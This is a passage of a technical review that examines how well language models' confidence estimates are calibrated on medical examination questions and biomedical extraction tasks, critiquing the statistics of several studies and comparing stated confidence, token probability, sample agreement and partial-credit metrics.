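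Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for the best specialty to 0.141 for the worst. Boie and colleagues call this a threefold difference and recommend reporting calibration by specialty. But 100 questions is a small sample, and small samples raise ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that gave 60 answers 95% confidence, 30 answers 85% and 10 answers 75% would have an expected ECE of 0.04, about the same as the best specialty's. The threefold difference is therefore measured against a figure that could be entirely due to chance.

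Chance could also explain much of the 0.10 gap between the best and worst specialties. Even if the models were equally accurate in all 20 specialties, at 88%, and overconfident by the same amount in each, the highest and lowest ECE would differ by chance. With 100 questions per specialty, the expected gap is about 0.05 if the six models make unrelated mistakes and 0.12 if they all miss the same questions. Real models share some mistakes, so averaging over six of them removes only part of the variation due to which questions were included.

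Some of the variation in accuracy across specialties is probably not due to chance. Chance alone would give each model a standard deviation of 2.8 to 3.6 points, but the observed values range from 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 to 6.5 for GPT-4o. Removing the chance component leaves about 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 and 5.5 for GPT-4o.

"Skin" had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE, and "Social and Preventive Medicine" had the lowest accuracy and the highest ECE. A model with the same confidence in every specialty would produce this pattern, so even real differences in accuracy do not show that the models are worse at judging their own answers in some specialties. Boie and colleagues suggest that preventive medicine may have more ambiguous answers, and they acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty or question style.

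### Counting confident errors

Boie and colleagues also take an ECE of 0.10 to mean that at least one in ten recommendations is "confidently wrong". That does not follow, as the hypothetical models below show.

| Confidence in every answer | Accuracy | ECE | Wrong answers with at least 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 | 10 in 100 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 | none |
| 85% | 95% | 0.10 | none |
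| 90% | 90% | 0 | 10 in 100 |

A weaker version of the claim is true. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. An ECE of 0.10 then implies that at least one answer in ten is wrong, but the model need not have been confident in those answers. Counting the wrong answers above a chosen confidence level gives the rate of confident errors directly.

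OpenAI's o3 is a counterexample. In *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams*, Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, one of them both with and without extended thinking, on 702 orthopaedic questions. They asked for only a letter, then for a confidence between 0 and 1, and measured calibration on 400 of the questions.

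| Model | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.023 | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4, extended thinking | 0.040 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.044 | 0.132 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.054 | 0.081 |
| GPT-4o | 0.062 | 0.143 |
| o3 | 0.181 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4 | 0.214 | 0.281 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.348 | 0.358 |

o3 answered 93.6% of all the questions correctly, so only 6.4% of its answers were wrong at any confidence. Overconfidence can account for at most about 0.064 of its ECE, and the rest must come from underconfidence. Its Brier score was the second best of the eight despite an ECE nearly eight times that of Claude Opus 4. A fitted correction that raised its confidence would probably remove most of the error.

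Claude Opus 4's ECE of 0.023 is close to what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on 400 questions. With extended thinking, its ECE was higher and its Brier score was lower, but the uncertainty intervals overlap on both measures. The service also required changing the temperature from 0 to 1, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking.

### Stated confidence and its weak link to correctness

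A model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even if its confidence doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini et al., 2025) tested 48 models on the 300 questions of a 2022 self-assessment examination for gastroenterologists. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 82% across models, but average confidence ranged only from 8.0 to 9.6. On questions that human test-takers found harder, the models' accuracy fell but their confidence stayed roughly the same.

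No model had an AUROC above 0.626. Naderi and colleagues count five models as better than random because their Brier scores were below 0.25, the score for always stating 50% confidence. A stricter baseline is the score a model would get by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence, and every model in their results did worse than that. OpenAI's o1-preview had the best Brier score, 0.157, but it would have scored 0.150 by always stating 81.6%, its accuracy.

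They chose their prompt to maximise accuracy, and they acknowledge that its combination of an expert role with step-by-step reasoning may have encouraged overconfidence. The models also did not receive the images that came with 138 of the questions. A well-calibrated model would have lowered its confidence whenever the missing image mattered.

In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 655 questions from five specialties, plus two GPT-4 paraphrases of each, and asked them to divide 100% among four options. Their main result is a correlation of −0.40 between accuracy and mean confidence in correct answers, which they interpret as weaker models being paradoxically more confident.

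That correlation doesn't measure calibration. If every model were overconfident by exactly 20 points, overall confidence would rise perfectly with accuracy across models, and all of them would still be badly calibrated. The small reported *p*-value (0.001) is also too small for a correlation of this size among 12 models. It fits 60 data points, one for each model in each specialty, which are not independent. The averages for individual models are more informative:

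| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | When right | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Four of the five most accurate models were underconfident on average, GPT-4o by 11 points. Qwen2-72B's average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly, but it was only two points more confident when right than when wrong. The negative correlation arose because several strong models were underconfident and most weak ones were greatly overconfident. The small gaps between the last two columns are more serious, because a doctor could not use such confidence scores to decide which answers to check.

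### Token probability for a single letter

The probability a model assigns to its answer letter is much more informative than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two measures in nine models on 2,522 MedQA questions. A single short prompt asked for an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. The models' typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100.

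AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability, which scored higher for all nine models. GPT-4o, for example, was right 89% of the time. With the best threshold on its stated confidence, a reviewer would have to check about 38% of its answers to catch 74% of its errors. With the best threshold on token probability, checking about 28% would catch 87%. Both thresholds were chosen on the same questions used to measure these results, so they may work slightly less well on new ones.

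Token probability also had a lower Brier score than stated confidence in every model, ranging from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.35 for Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.10 to 0.42 for stated confidence. Its advantage in calibration itself was less consistent. When Bentegeac and colleagues also computed ECE with adaptive bins, stated confidence sometimes did better in the larger models.

The raw probabilities overstated the chance that an answer was right. Gemma 2 9B's Brier score of 0.35 was worse than the 0.25 it would get by always giving 50%, although its AUROC was 0.74. For GPT-4o, the best threshold for separating right from wrong answers rounded to 100%. These probabilities are useful for ranking answers, but they need a fitted correction before they can be read as chances of being right.

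The ranking also weakened in one other language, Chinese. On questions from mainland China, AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest models. Bentegeac and colleagues think these models were trained on too little Chinese text.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared more confidence measures, using ten open models and 1,810 questions. The questions cover six common specialties, such as cardiology, and five less studied fields, such as occupational therapy. A language model also sorted them into six types, including diagnosis, treatment and definition. The measures were the average token probability over the answer, the probability of the whole answer, the confidence the model stated in response to a second request, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely ten sampled answers spread over the options.

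Semantic entropy did best overall. The researchers shuffled the options before every sample, which probably helped, because a model that picks an option by its position will then give different answers across samples and appear uncertain. The table shows results for semantic entropy at a sampling temperature of 1.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | general | 42.2% | 0.868 | 0.101 | 0.153 |
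| Llama 3.1 8B | general | 58.3% | 0.806 | 0.048 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | general | 78.4% | 0.873 | 0.040 | 0.104 |
| Mistral 7B | general | 47.4% | 0.665 | 0.078 | 0.293 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama 3 8B | biomedical | 66.6% | 0.781 | 0.030 | 0.169 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | biomedical | 69.9% | 0.856 | 0.093 | 0.140 |
| s1.1 32B | reasoning | 83.7% | 0.852 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | reasoning | 76.7% | 0.898 | 0.119 | 0.113 |

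All of these models except Mistral 7B had a better Brier score than they would have had by giving their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, unlike the models that stated their confidence on gastroenterology questions. The ECEs warrant more caution because they depend partly on how the researchers converted entropy to a probability.

Neither biomedical training nor reasoning consistently improved confidence estimates. The small biomedical model had a lower ECE than the general model of the same size but a slightly worse AUROC. The large biomedical model did worse than Llama 3.1 70B on both measures. DeepSeek-R1 had the best AUROC in the table but also the worst ECE. Testoni and Calixto report that it was more accurate and better calibrated at their usual temperature of 0.6, with the best calibration in about half of the specialties.

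No model was best for every kind of question. On questions about procedures, OpenBioLLM 70B was the most accurate, with 71.5%, but had the worst calibration and ranking. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than Llama 3.1 70B but less well calibrated. The difference in their Brier scores had a *p*-value of 0.05, which is weak evidence because the study includes many such comparisons and has only 145 questions per common specialty.

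The results for speech-language pathology look wrong. All ten models scored between 27% and 35%, little better than guessing among four options, but between 57% and 93% in the other less studied fields. The question set's creators had found the same, and a faulty answer key is one possible reason. In a separate test of GPT-4.1, the average of ECE and Brier score for this field was 0.016, with 31% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.50. These figures are incompatible, because a Brier score that low would require confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

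Testoni and Calixto also tried a measure that needs less computation for the two reasoning models. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of "Wait" in each chain of thought, then fitted a formula to predict correctness from these counts. On the common specialties, the formula's ECE was 0.014 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.039 for s1.1, lower than semantic entropy's 0.051 and 0.065. But they fitted the formula on 40% of the exam questions with their answers, while the other measures had no such fitting. The formula's AUROC was lower than semantic entropy's for both models, and for s1.1 it was no better than that of the probability of the whole answer (0.769 against 0.773).

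Testoni and Calixto's main result agrees with an earlier study by Savage and colleagues (2025) of open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment. They report that, in that study, agreement among sampled answers ranked answers better than the alternatives and was better calibrated, though still imperfectly.

These findings are compatible with those of Bentegeac and colleagues, who measured the probability of a single answer letter and did not compare it with sample agreement. In a free-text answer, token probability also reflects the choice of words. Testoni and Calixto's models had to begin with the answer letter, so its probability could have been measured separately, but the study averaged over the whole answer. Bentegeac and colleagues saw a similar drop in performance when they used the whole response. For Llama 3.1 70B, AUROC was 0.84 for the letter and 0.77 for the response, most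 of which was fixed wording.

Agreement between samples is a poor measure of confidence when a model repeats the same mistake. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used questions designed to defeat familiar patterns of medical reasoning. Even the best models tested, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, had low accuracy and were overconfident as measured by sample agreement. Smaller models were more overconfident.

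### Changing the prompt

Vogl (2024), in *LLM Calibration*, a thesis from Vienna, set out to test the hypothesis that chain-of-thought prompting would calibrate medical answers better than corrections applied afterwards. Later studies give little reason to expect a prompt to do so, although their results vary with the measure used.

Bentegeac and colleagues compared their plain prompt with three variations: telling the model it was a medical expert, asking for confidence from 0 to 1, and adding three solved examples. The examples raised the AUROC of token probability from 0.70 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.73 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B. The other changes made little difference, and no prompt clearly helped the larger models.

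Naderi, Atf and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for Accuracy and Confidence Elicitation in Medical LLMs*, tested 156 combinations of model, prompt style, temperature and confidence scale on Persian board examination questions. Chain-of-thought prompts made the five models more accurate but also overconfident. Emotional prompts inflated confidence further. This is a possible concern for the orthopaedic study, whose prompt warned the model that it would be barred from working if it failed the examination.

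Extra prompting can reduce the accuracy of a model with medical training. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, tested Google's MedGemma on 4,183 MedMCQA questions and 1,000 questions about research abstracts. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy by 5.7%, and solved examples lowered it by 11.9%. The examples also raised a measure of position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list, from 0.14 to 0.47.

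Sadanandan and Behzadan found that choosing the option with the highest token probability was more accurate than any prompt they tested that had the model write its answer. This method was 51.8% accurate for the 4-billion-parameter version and 64.5% for the 27-billion one. They did not measure calibration, but a prompt that lowers accuracy makes an overconfident model worse calibrated unless its confidence also falls.

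Chain-of-thought prompting looks better in *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, which compared one model under three prompts with a consensus of human experts.

| Prompt | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.291 | 0.279 |
| Chain of thought | 0.238 | 0.247 |
| Self-reflection | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Human consensus | 0.152 | 0.252 |

The study did not test whether the differences between prompts could be due to chance. The Brier score improved more than ECE did, so part of its improvement may come from higher accuracy or better ranking. This pattern is clearer in the human results, where ECE was about the same as the model's but the Brier score was far better. The study also seems to reverse the usual labels for reliability curves, calling a curve above the diagonal overconfident when it means underconfidence.

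*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) ran a broader test on medical images, averaging results over several question sets and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting brought little or no benefit. Most variations on a plain request for confidence failed to improve calibration or made it worse, except asking for several guesses with a probability for each. Overall, sampling gave better calibration than stated confidence but required more computation.

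Prompts can also make a model more confident without making it better calibrated. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, models estimated the probability that a patient's epileptic seizures began in each of several brain regions. The researchers defined confidence as 1 minus the normalised entropy of these estimates, so it rises as a model concentrates probability on fewer regions. Solved examples raised confidence by 13.75%, examples with an epilepsy specialist's reasoning by 21%, and combining repeated answers by 35.25%. Whether these increases improve calibration depends on how much accuracy also improved, and the researchers warn that high confidence did not guarantee a correct answer.

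### What examinations leave out

Examination questions leave out part of a doctor's work, because someone has already selected the relevant symptoms and test results, decided what to ask, and usually listed the possible answers, exactly one of which is right. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) comes closer to practice by having models rate proposed answers based on consultation dialogues. In a real consultation, a doctor must also notice when a crucial question has not yet been asked.

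Models without special training have been very poor at noticing such gaps. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested them on notes from MIMIC, a database of hospital records. Their diagnostic accuracy was 20% to 22%, and the best model's accuracy in recognising diagnostic uncertainty was 5.7%. Fine-tuning for this task raised accuracy in recognising uncertainty to between 59% and 66%, so the notes contain usable signs of missing evidence. An examination that always supplies enough information cannot test whether a model notices when evidence is missing.

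A model's confidence in an examination answer is also the probability that the answer matches the key, which can differ from the probability that a patient has the disease. Suppose a case makes pneumonia 60% likely and three other diseases less likely. "Pneumonia" is the right answer to "What is the most likely diagnosis?", and a model can be 99% confident of matching the key. A doctor who read that figure as a 99% chance of pneumonia might stop investigating too soon. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, give a related warning that the probability a model assigns to its next word is different from a pre-test probability. Pre-test probability is the chance, before a test result arrives, that a patient has a disease. Doctors use it to decide whether to order the test and how to interpret the result.

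The chance that a diagnosis is correct depends on how common the disease is among the patients a doctor sees. Examiners choose cases to test knowledge, so a rare disease may appear far more often in an examination than in a clinic. A correction fitted to examination answers can therefore fail on real patients, even in the same specialty. Errors also differ in the harm they cause. ECE and the Brier score give a missed heart attack the same weight as a forgotten definition, but a hospital setting a threshold for human review would have to treat them very differently.

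## Biomedical text tasks where answers can be partly right

Researchers and hospitals also use language models to pull information out of text, such as the diseases named in an article, the symptoms in a patient's notes or the sentence in a trial report that explains how patients were randomised. The usual definition of calibration fits these tasks badly because it requires every answer to be right or wrong. A list of diseases can be missing just one, and "stomach pain" is partly right when the reference answer is "pain in the middle of his stomach". These answers also have no single token whose probability could serve as the model's confidence, as the letter's probability can in a multiple-choice test.

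### Three entities out of four

Suppose a patient's note mentions four diseases. A model lists three of them, adds nothing false, and gives its list 80% confidence. Whether it was overconfident depends on the marking:

| Marking | Score | Confidence minus score |
|---|---|---|
| All four or nothing | 0 | +80 points |
| Share of diseases found | 0.75 | +5 points |
| F1 | 0.86 | −6 points |
| Each listed disease separately | 1, 1 and 1 | −20 points each |

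F1, a common score for extraction tasks, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Precision is the share of listed items that are right (here 100%), and recall is the share of true items that the model found (here 75%). The last row excludes the missing disease because a model gives no confidence for an item it did not list.

*Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a confidence of 80% could mean either that the answer has an 80% chance of being completely right or that it is certainly 80% right. All-or-nothing marking suits the first meaning, and partial credit suits the second.

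To allow partial credit in ECE, a researcher gives each answer a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 and replaces the accuracy of each bin with its average score $\bar s_b$:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{partial}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar s_b - \text{conf}_b\right|.$$

This can hide large differences between models. For example, two models might each find 75% of the diseases in 100 notes with four diseases each, always stating 80% confidence. One could find three diseases in every note, while the other finds all four in 75 notes and none in the other 25.

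| Model | ECE, all or nothing | ECE, partial credit | Brier score, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Erratic | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Someone who needs complete lists can rely on the erratic model's 80% confidence but not on the steady model's. The two models have the same partial-credit ECE but different Brier scores.

Huang and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by asking for a confidence at each level of correctness. Their measure, ECE-M, computes an ECE for every level $s$ and weights it by how often answers reach that level:

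$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_s P(\text{score} = s)\;\text{ECE}(s).$$

If both models assign an 80% probability to being completely right and a 20% probability to being completely wrong, the erratic model's ECE-M is 0.05. The steady model's ECE-M is 1 because all its answers reach the same level of correctness, to which it assigns no probability.

Huang and colleagues obtained such a distribution either by having models grade their own answers repeatedly or by comparing each answer with other samples. Comparing samples gave the lower ECE-M on three sets of long-form questions, but on news summaries its ECE-M was 64.5%, against 15.2% for self-grading. Good summaries of the same article can differ a lot, so disagreement among them is weak evidence of error.

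### Flex-ECE on thirteen biomedical datasets

The largest test of partial credit in biomedicine comes from a team at IQVIA, a healthcare data company. *Can AI Grade Its Own Work?* (de Oliveira, Hwang and Nanavati, 2025), an early version of this work, describes three ways of estimating confidence. The verbal strategy asks the model for its confidence, and self-consistency averages the similarity between the response and other samples. The hybrid strategy starts from the stated confidence and raises or lowers it according to the samples.

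The study tested GPT-3.5 and MedLLaMA 13B, an open model fine-tuned for biomedicine. The table gives each model's performance score, then its calibration error with stated confidence, with sample agreement and with the hybrid method.

| Task | GPT-3.5: score | GPT-3.5: errors | MedLLaMA: score | MedLLaMA: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding named entities | 0.51 | 0.45, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.57, 0.07, 0.56 |
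| Extracting relations | 0.41 | 0.50, 0.44, 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.70, 0.13, 0.59 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.93 | 0.12, 0.12, 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.27, 0.24, 0.41 |
| Classifying documents | 0.58 | 0.30, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.70, 0.08, 0.34 |
| Answering questions | 0.81 | 0.13, 0.18, 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.27, 0.29, 0.12 |

De Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the weaker model was more reliable when confidence came from samples. This is fair for named entities, where MedLLaMA's calibration error was only 0.07, but less convincing for relations. A model with a score of 0.14 that claimed 0% confidence in every answer would have an error of about 0.14, so an error of 0.13 is weak evidence of reliability.

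GPT-3.5's stated confidence was worst calibrated on the tasks where the model scored lowest. On every task except sentence similarity, its score and its calibration error add up to between 0.88 and 0.96, as they would if the model stated roughly 90% confidence regardless of the task.

The full study, *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* (2025), covers nine models and all 13 datasets of BLURB, a biomedical benchmark with six kinds of task. It introduces Flex-ECE, an adaptation of ECE that gives credit for partly correct responses, in the spirit of the formula above. Average Flex-ECE was:

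| Grouped by | Result |
|---|---|
| Strategy | 27.3% for sample agreement, 42.0% for stated confidence, 44.2% for the hybrid |
| Task | from 23.9% for extracting a trial's population, intervention, comparison and outcome to 46.6% for extracting relations |
| Model | 29.8% for the best, Medicine-Llama3-8B |

No model was best everywhere. Flan-T5-XXL, a general model, ranked first on five of the 13 datasets although Medicine-Llama3-8B had the best average.

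The hybrid had been the best strategy for GPT-3.5 in the early test, but it was the worst here. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (2026) tested newer models, repeating each question 20 times. Its Top Weighted Score, which appears to combine votes with stated confidence, was the best-calibrated measure for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude, its ECE was 0.192, compared with 0.284 for the average stated confidence, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. "Hybrid" can mean many formulas, so these results are limited evidence about combining signals in general.

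The IQVIA team also fitted two corrections to answers with known scores. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the average score in its bin. The best average Flex-ECEs after correction were between 0.1% and 4.1%. So most of the miscalibration was easy to remove, though corrected confidences can have a low error without being informative.

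### A confidence for every extracted item

Another approach is to mark each extracted item as right or wrong, so that ordinary ECE can be used. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) did this for GPT-4.1, using each item's length-normalised token probability as its confidence. On US drug labels, 97.7% of about 110,000 items were correct and ECE was 0.018, mostly because the model was slightly underconfident. On 100 chest X-ray reports, about 80% of items were correct and ECE was 0.147 because the model was overconfident.

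They attribute the reversal to differences between the documents, but the marking also differed. For the drug labels, another language model judged whether the text supported each item. For the X-ray reports, an item had to match the physicians' annotation exactly in both wording and category, so "pleural effusion" was marked wrong if the physicians had written "effusion". Stricter marking lowers accuracy without changing confidence, so it makes any model look more overconfident.

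Some subsets also had worse results than the averages. In the sections of drug labels on use in children, only 74.3% of items were correct and ECE was 0.214. On X-ray findings that the radiologist had expressed as uncertain, only 30.5% of GPT-4.1's items were correct and ECE was 0.525. Its average confidence on these findings was about 83% if it was overconfident throughout, and lower otherwise.

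The task is difficult partly because the model has to guess the annotators' conventions. Five solved examples in the prompt raised GPT-4.1's F1 on the X-ray reports from 0.746 to 0.826, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.724 to 0.841. With these examples, GPT-4.1 still missed 14% of the annotated entities. Missed entities have no confidence score, so its ECE doesn't include them.

Shrestha and Kim then set a confidence threshold on half the data so that at most 10% of the accepted items would be wrong. This left 59.3% of GPT-4.1's items and 19.6% of Llama 4 Maverick's for human review. On the other half of the data, 12.4% and 13.0% of the accepted items were wrong, which exceeds the limit they describe as guaranteed. This can easily happen when a threshold only just meets the limit on the sample used to set it.

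### Adding or averaging the tokens of a label

An answer that is simply right or wrong may still have several tokens, and how researchers combine their scores can determine which model looks better calibrated. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) had models classify 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. They first used single letters as labels, but in five of nine configurations the model gave every sentence the same letter, so they scored the full label names, which have three to five tokens.

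The summed score of a label is the logarithm of the product of its token probabilities. The averaged score is the summed score divided by the number of tokens, or the logarithm of the length-normalised probability. In both cases, exponentiating the scores and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives a probability for each label.

They compared BioMistral, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on biomedical articles, with Mistral's own instruction-tuned model of the same size. Each model ran at three levels of numerical precision and with two prompt templates, giving six matched comparisons. Lowering the precision ("quantisation") lets a model run on cheaper hardware. BioMistral had the lower ECE in all six comparisons when scores were summed, but the instruction-tuned model did in all six when scores were averaged. The table averages the results over the three precisions and adds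 the base model.

| Model and template | Accuracy (summed) | ECE, summed | ECE, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, structured | 69.6% | 0.264 | 0.033 |
| Instruction-tuned, bare | 66.7% | 0.209 | 0.159 |
| BioMistral, structured | 63.5% | 0.107 | 0.270 |
| BioMistral, bare | 70.0% | 0.088 | 0.309 |
| Base, structured | 36.4% | 0.165 | 0.066 |
| Base, bare | 54.1% | 0.067 | 0.192 |

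The reversal happens because averaging flattens the probabilities. If every label has four tokens, dividing the summed scores by four is the same as taking the fourth root of each label's probability and rescaling. Accuracy can't explain the reversal, since the scoring rule changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points for BioMistral and the instruction-tuned model.

Suppose two hypothetical models are each right 70% of the time. The moderate model gives its chosen label 80% and the other four labels 5% each. The fourth roots of these probabilities are about 0.946 and 0.473, so after rescaling the chosen label has only 33%, and the model's confidence goes from 10 points too high to 37 points too low. The extreme model gives its chosen label 99.96% and the others 0.01% each. The fourth roots are about 1 and 0.1, so after rescaling the chosen label has 71%, and the model's confidence goes from 30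 points too high to almost exactly right.

Dividing the summed scores by label length amounts to temperature scaling, with the temperature set by the length of the labels. When Rasmussen and Qin fitted temperatures to the summed scores, they got 2.2 to 4.6 for the instruction-tuned model and only 1.25 to 1.67 for BioMistral. Dividing by three to five is therefore roughly right for the instruction-tuned model but far too much for BioMistral. After fitting, the average ECE on 200 test sentences was about 0.08 for both models, so BioMistral no longer had an advantage.

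They caution that they did not fit temperatures to the averaged scores, so the reversal might persist after such a correction. If all labels had the same length, it would disappear, because the two rules would give identical probabilities after fitting. Any remaining difference would come from the unequal lengths, which can also change the chosen label. For example, a three-token label with a probability of 0.55 per token has a summed probability of 0.166, while a five-token label with 0.60 per token has 0.078, so summing favours the short label and averaging the long one.

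The scoring rule also reverses the comparison between prompts. For all three models, the bare template had the lower ECE with summed scores, and the structured template had the lower ECE with averaged scores. The choice of template also changed accuracy, by 3 points for the instruction-tuned model, nearly 7 for BioMistral and 18 for the base model, and changed which model was most accurate.

An automated search selected both templates by their results with BioMistral on 100 test sentences, and the instruction-tuned model ran without its chat template. These are reasons to distrust the ranking of the models, but they don't affect the arithmetic. Of the two rules, only the summed one can be read directly as the model's probability for each label, given that it must produce one of the five.

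### Checking the reports of clinical trials

CONSORT is a checklist of what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Jeon and Lee (2025), in *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities*, gave 50 trial reports to two 27-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and its medical version MedGemma, and asked them to extract the sentences that address particular checklist items. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, one assigned the role of an expert auditor, and one supplied solved examples. The models also stated how confident they were.

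| Model | Average confidence | Average F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 83.9% | 0.062 | 0.777 |
| MedGemma | 83.1% | 0.089 | 0.742 |

In both rows, ECE is exactly the average confidence minus the average F1. It is this large mainly because F1, which compares the extracted sentences with those that experts chose, is very low. Jeon and Lee say that their strict similarity threshold probably lowered the scores. The stated confidence may also have been an estimate of the chance that the report covers the item, which a different sentence could also support. The figures therefore don't show that the models' judgements about the reports were 75 points too confident.

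To compare models whose scores differ in level, Jeon and Lee propose a relative calibration error. It stretches each model's scores $s$ so that its worst becomes 0 and its best becomes 1, then computes the usual weighted gap:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}, \qquad \text{RCE} = \sum_b w_b\,\left|\text{conf}_b - \bar s'_b\right|,$$

where $w_b$ is the share of answers in bin $b$. This does not measure whether confidence can be taken at face value. If a model's scores run from 0 to 0.5, its half-right answers count as perfect, and one unusually good answer can change the scale for all the rest. If they already run from 0 to 1, nothing changes. The published code also leaves answers with 100% confidence out of every bin, so the most confident errors add nothing to the total.

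The paper reports that the auditor role produced the most overconfidence and that solved examples reduced it. Its average confidences support this for only one of the models:

| Prompt | Gemma 3 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Auditor role | 91.0% | 74.8% |
| Solved examples | 70.0% | 94.1% |

According to Jeon and Lee, F1 hardly differed between prompts, so differences in overconfidence must have come mostly from differences in confidence. This implies that solved examples made Gemma 3 less overconfident and MedGemma more so. The auditor role gave MedGemma its lowest confidence. Confidence was only weakly related to F1 in both models, with rank correlations of 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.08 for MedGemma. The paper gives the number of evaluations as 1,986 in one place and 3,936 in another, while its design implies 3,432.

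Report checking is much easier to evaluate when it is posed as a yes-or-no question. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) asked models whether a report contained an inconsistency and used the probability of a single true-or-false token as the confidence. ECE was 0.085 for Qwen3-32B, 0.137 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.185 for Gemma 3 27B. Most of the much smaller domain-specific BERT models did better, at about 0.03. In this format, the confidence covers only whether there is an error, not where it is or what kind.

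### Underconfidence after a gain in accuracy

Calibration error can also rise because a model has improved. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, Abumelha, AL-Malaise AL-Ghamdi and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral Nemo, an open instruction-tuned model, to find features such as "no relief with asthma inhaler" in notes written by medical students. After ordinary fine-tuning, they added a penalty for extractions that were both confident and wrong. They gave partial credit by scoring each feature on how many short strings of characters it shared with the experts' version.

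| Measure | Start of the penalty stage | End |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.819 | 0.986 |
| Average confidence | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ECE | 0.060 | 0.147 |
| Brier score | 0.087 | 0.036 |

At the end, average F1 was 0.146 above average confidence, which accounts for nearly all of the ECE of 0.147. The model had become underconfident because its answers improved while its confidence stayed the same. The penalty may explain this, since it discourages confident errors but never rewards higher confidence in a correct extraction.

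The Brier score improved because it also counts how much the errors vary from one feature to the next. With $d$ for the difference between confidence and score on each feature,

$$\text{Brier} = (\text{average of } d)^2 + \text{variance of } d.$$

The first term rose from about 0.0004 to 0.021, but the variance fell from about 0.087 to 0.015. Early in training, extractions given a confidence near 84% were a mix of good and bad. By the end, nearly all were good, and the confidence was too low by a similar amount for most of them. A fitted correction can remove most of that kind of error.

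Abumelha and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, and argue that in medicine underconfidence is the safer fault. It is safer, but it also creates unnecessary review. At the end of training, features with 80% to 90% confidence had an average F1 of at least 0.93, and those above 90% had 0.98. If a program sent everything below 90% to human reviewers, they would spend most of their time on correct extractions. The model may be somewhat less underconfident on new notes, because its F1 of 0.986 is higher than the 0.973 it reached on held-out notes, and the calibration figures may come partly from notes used in training.
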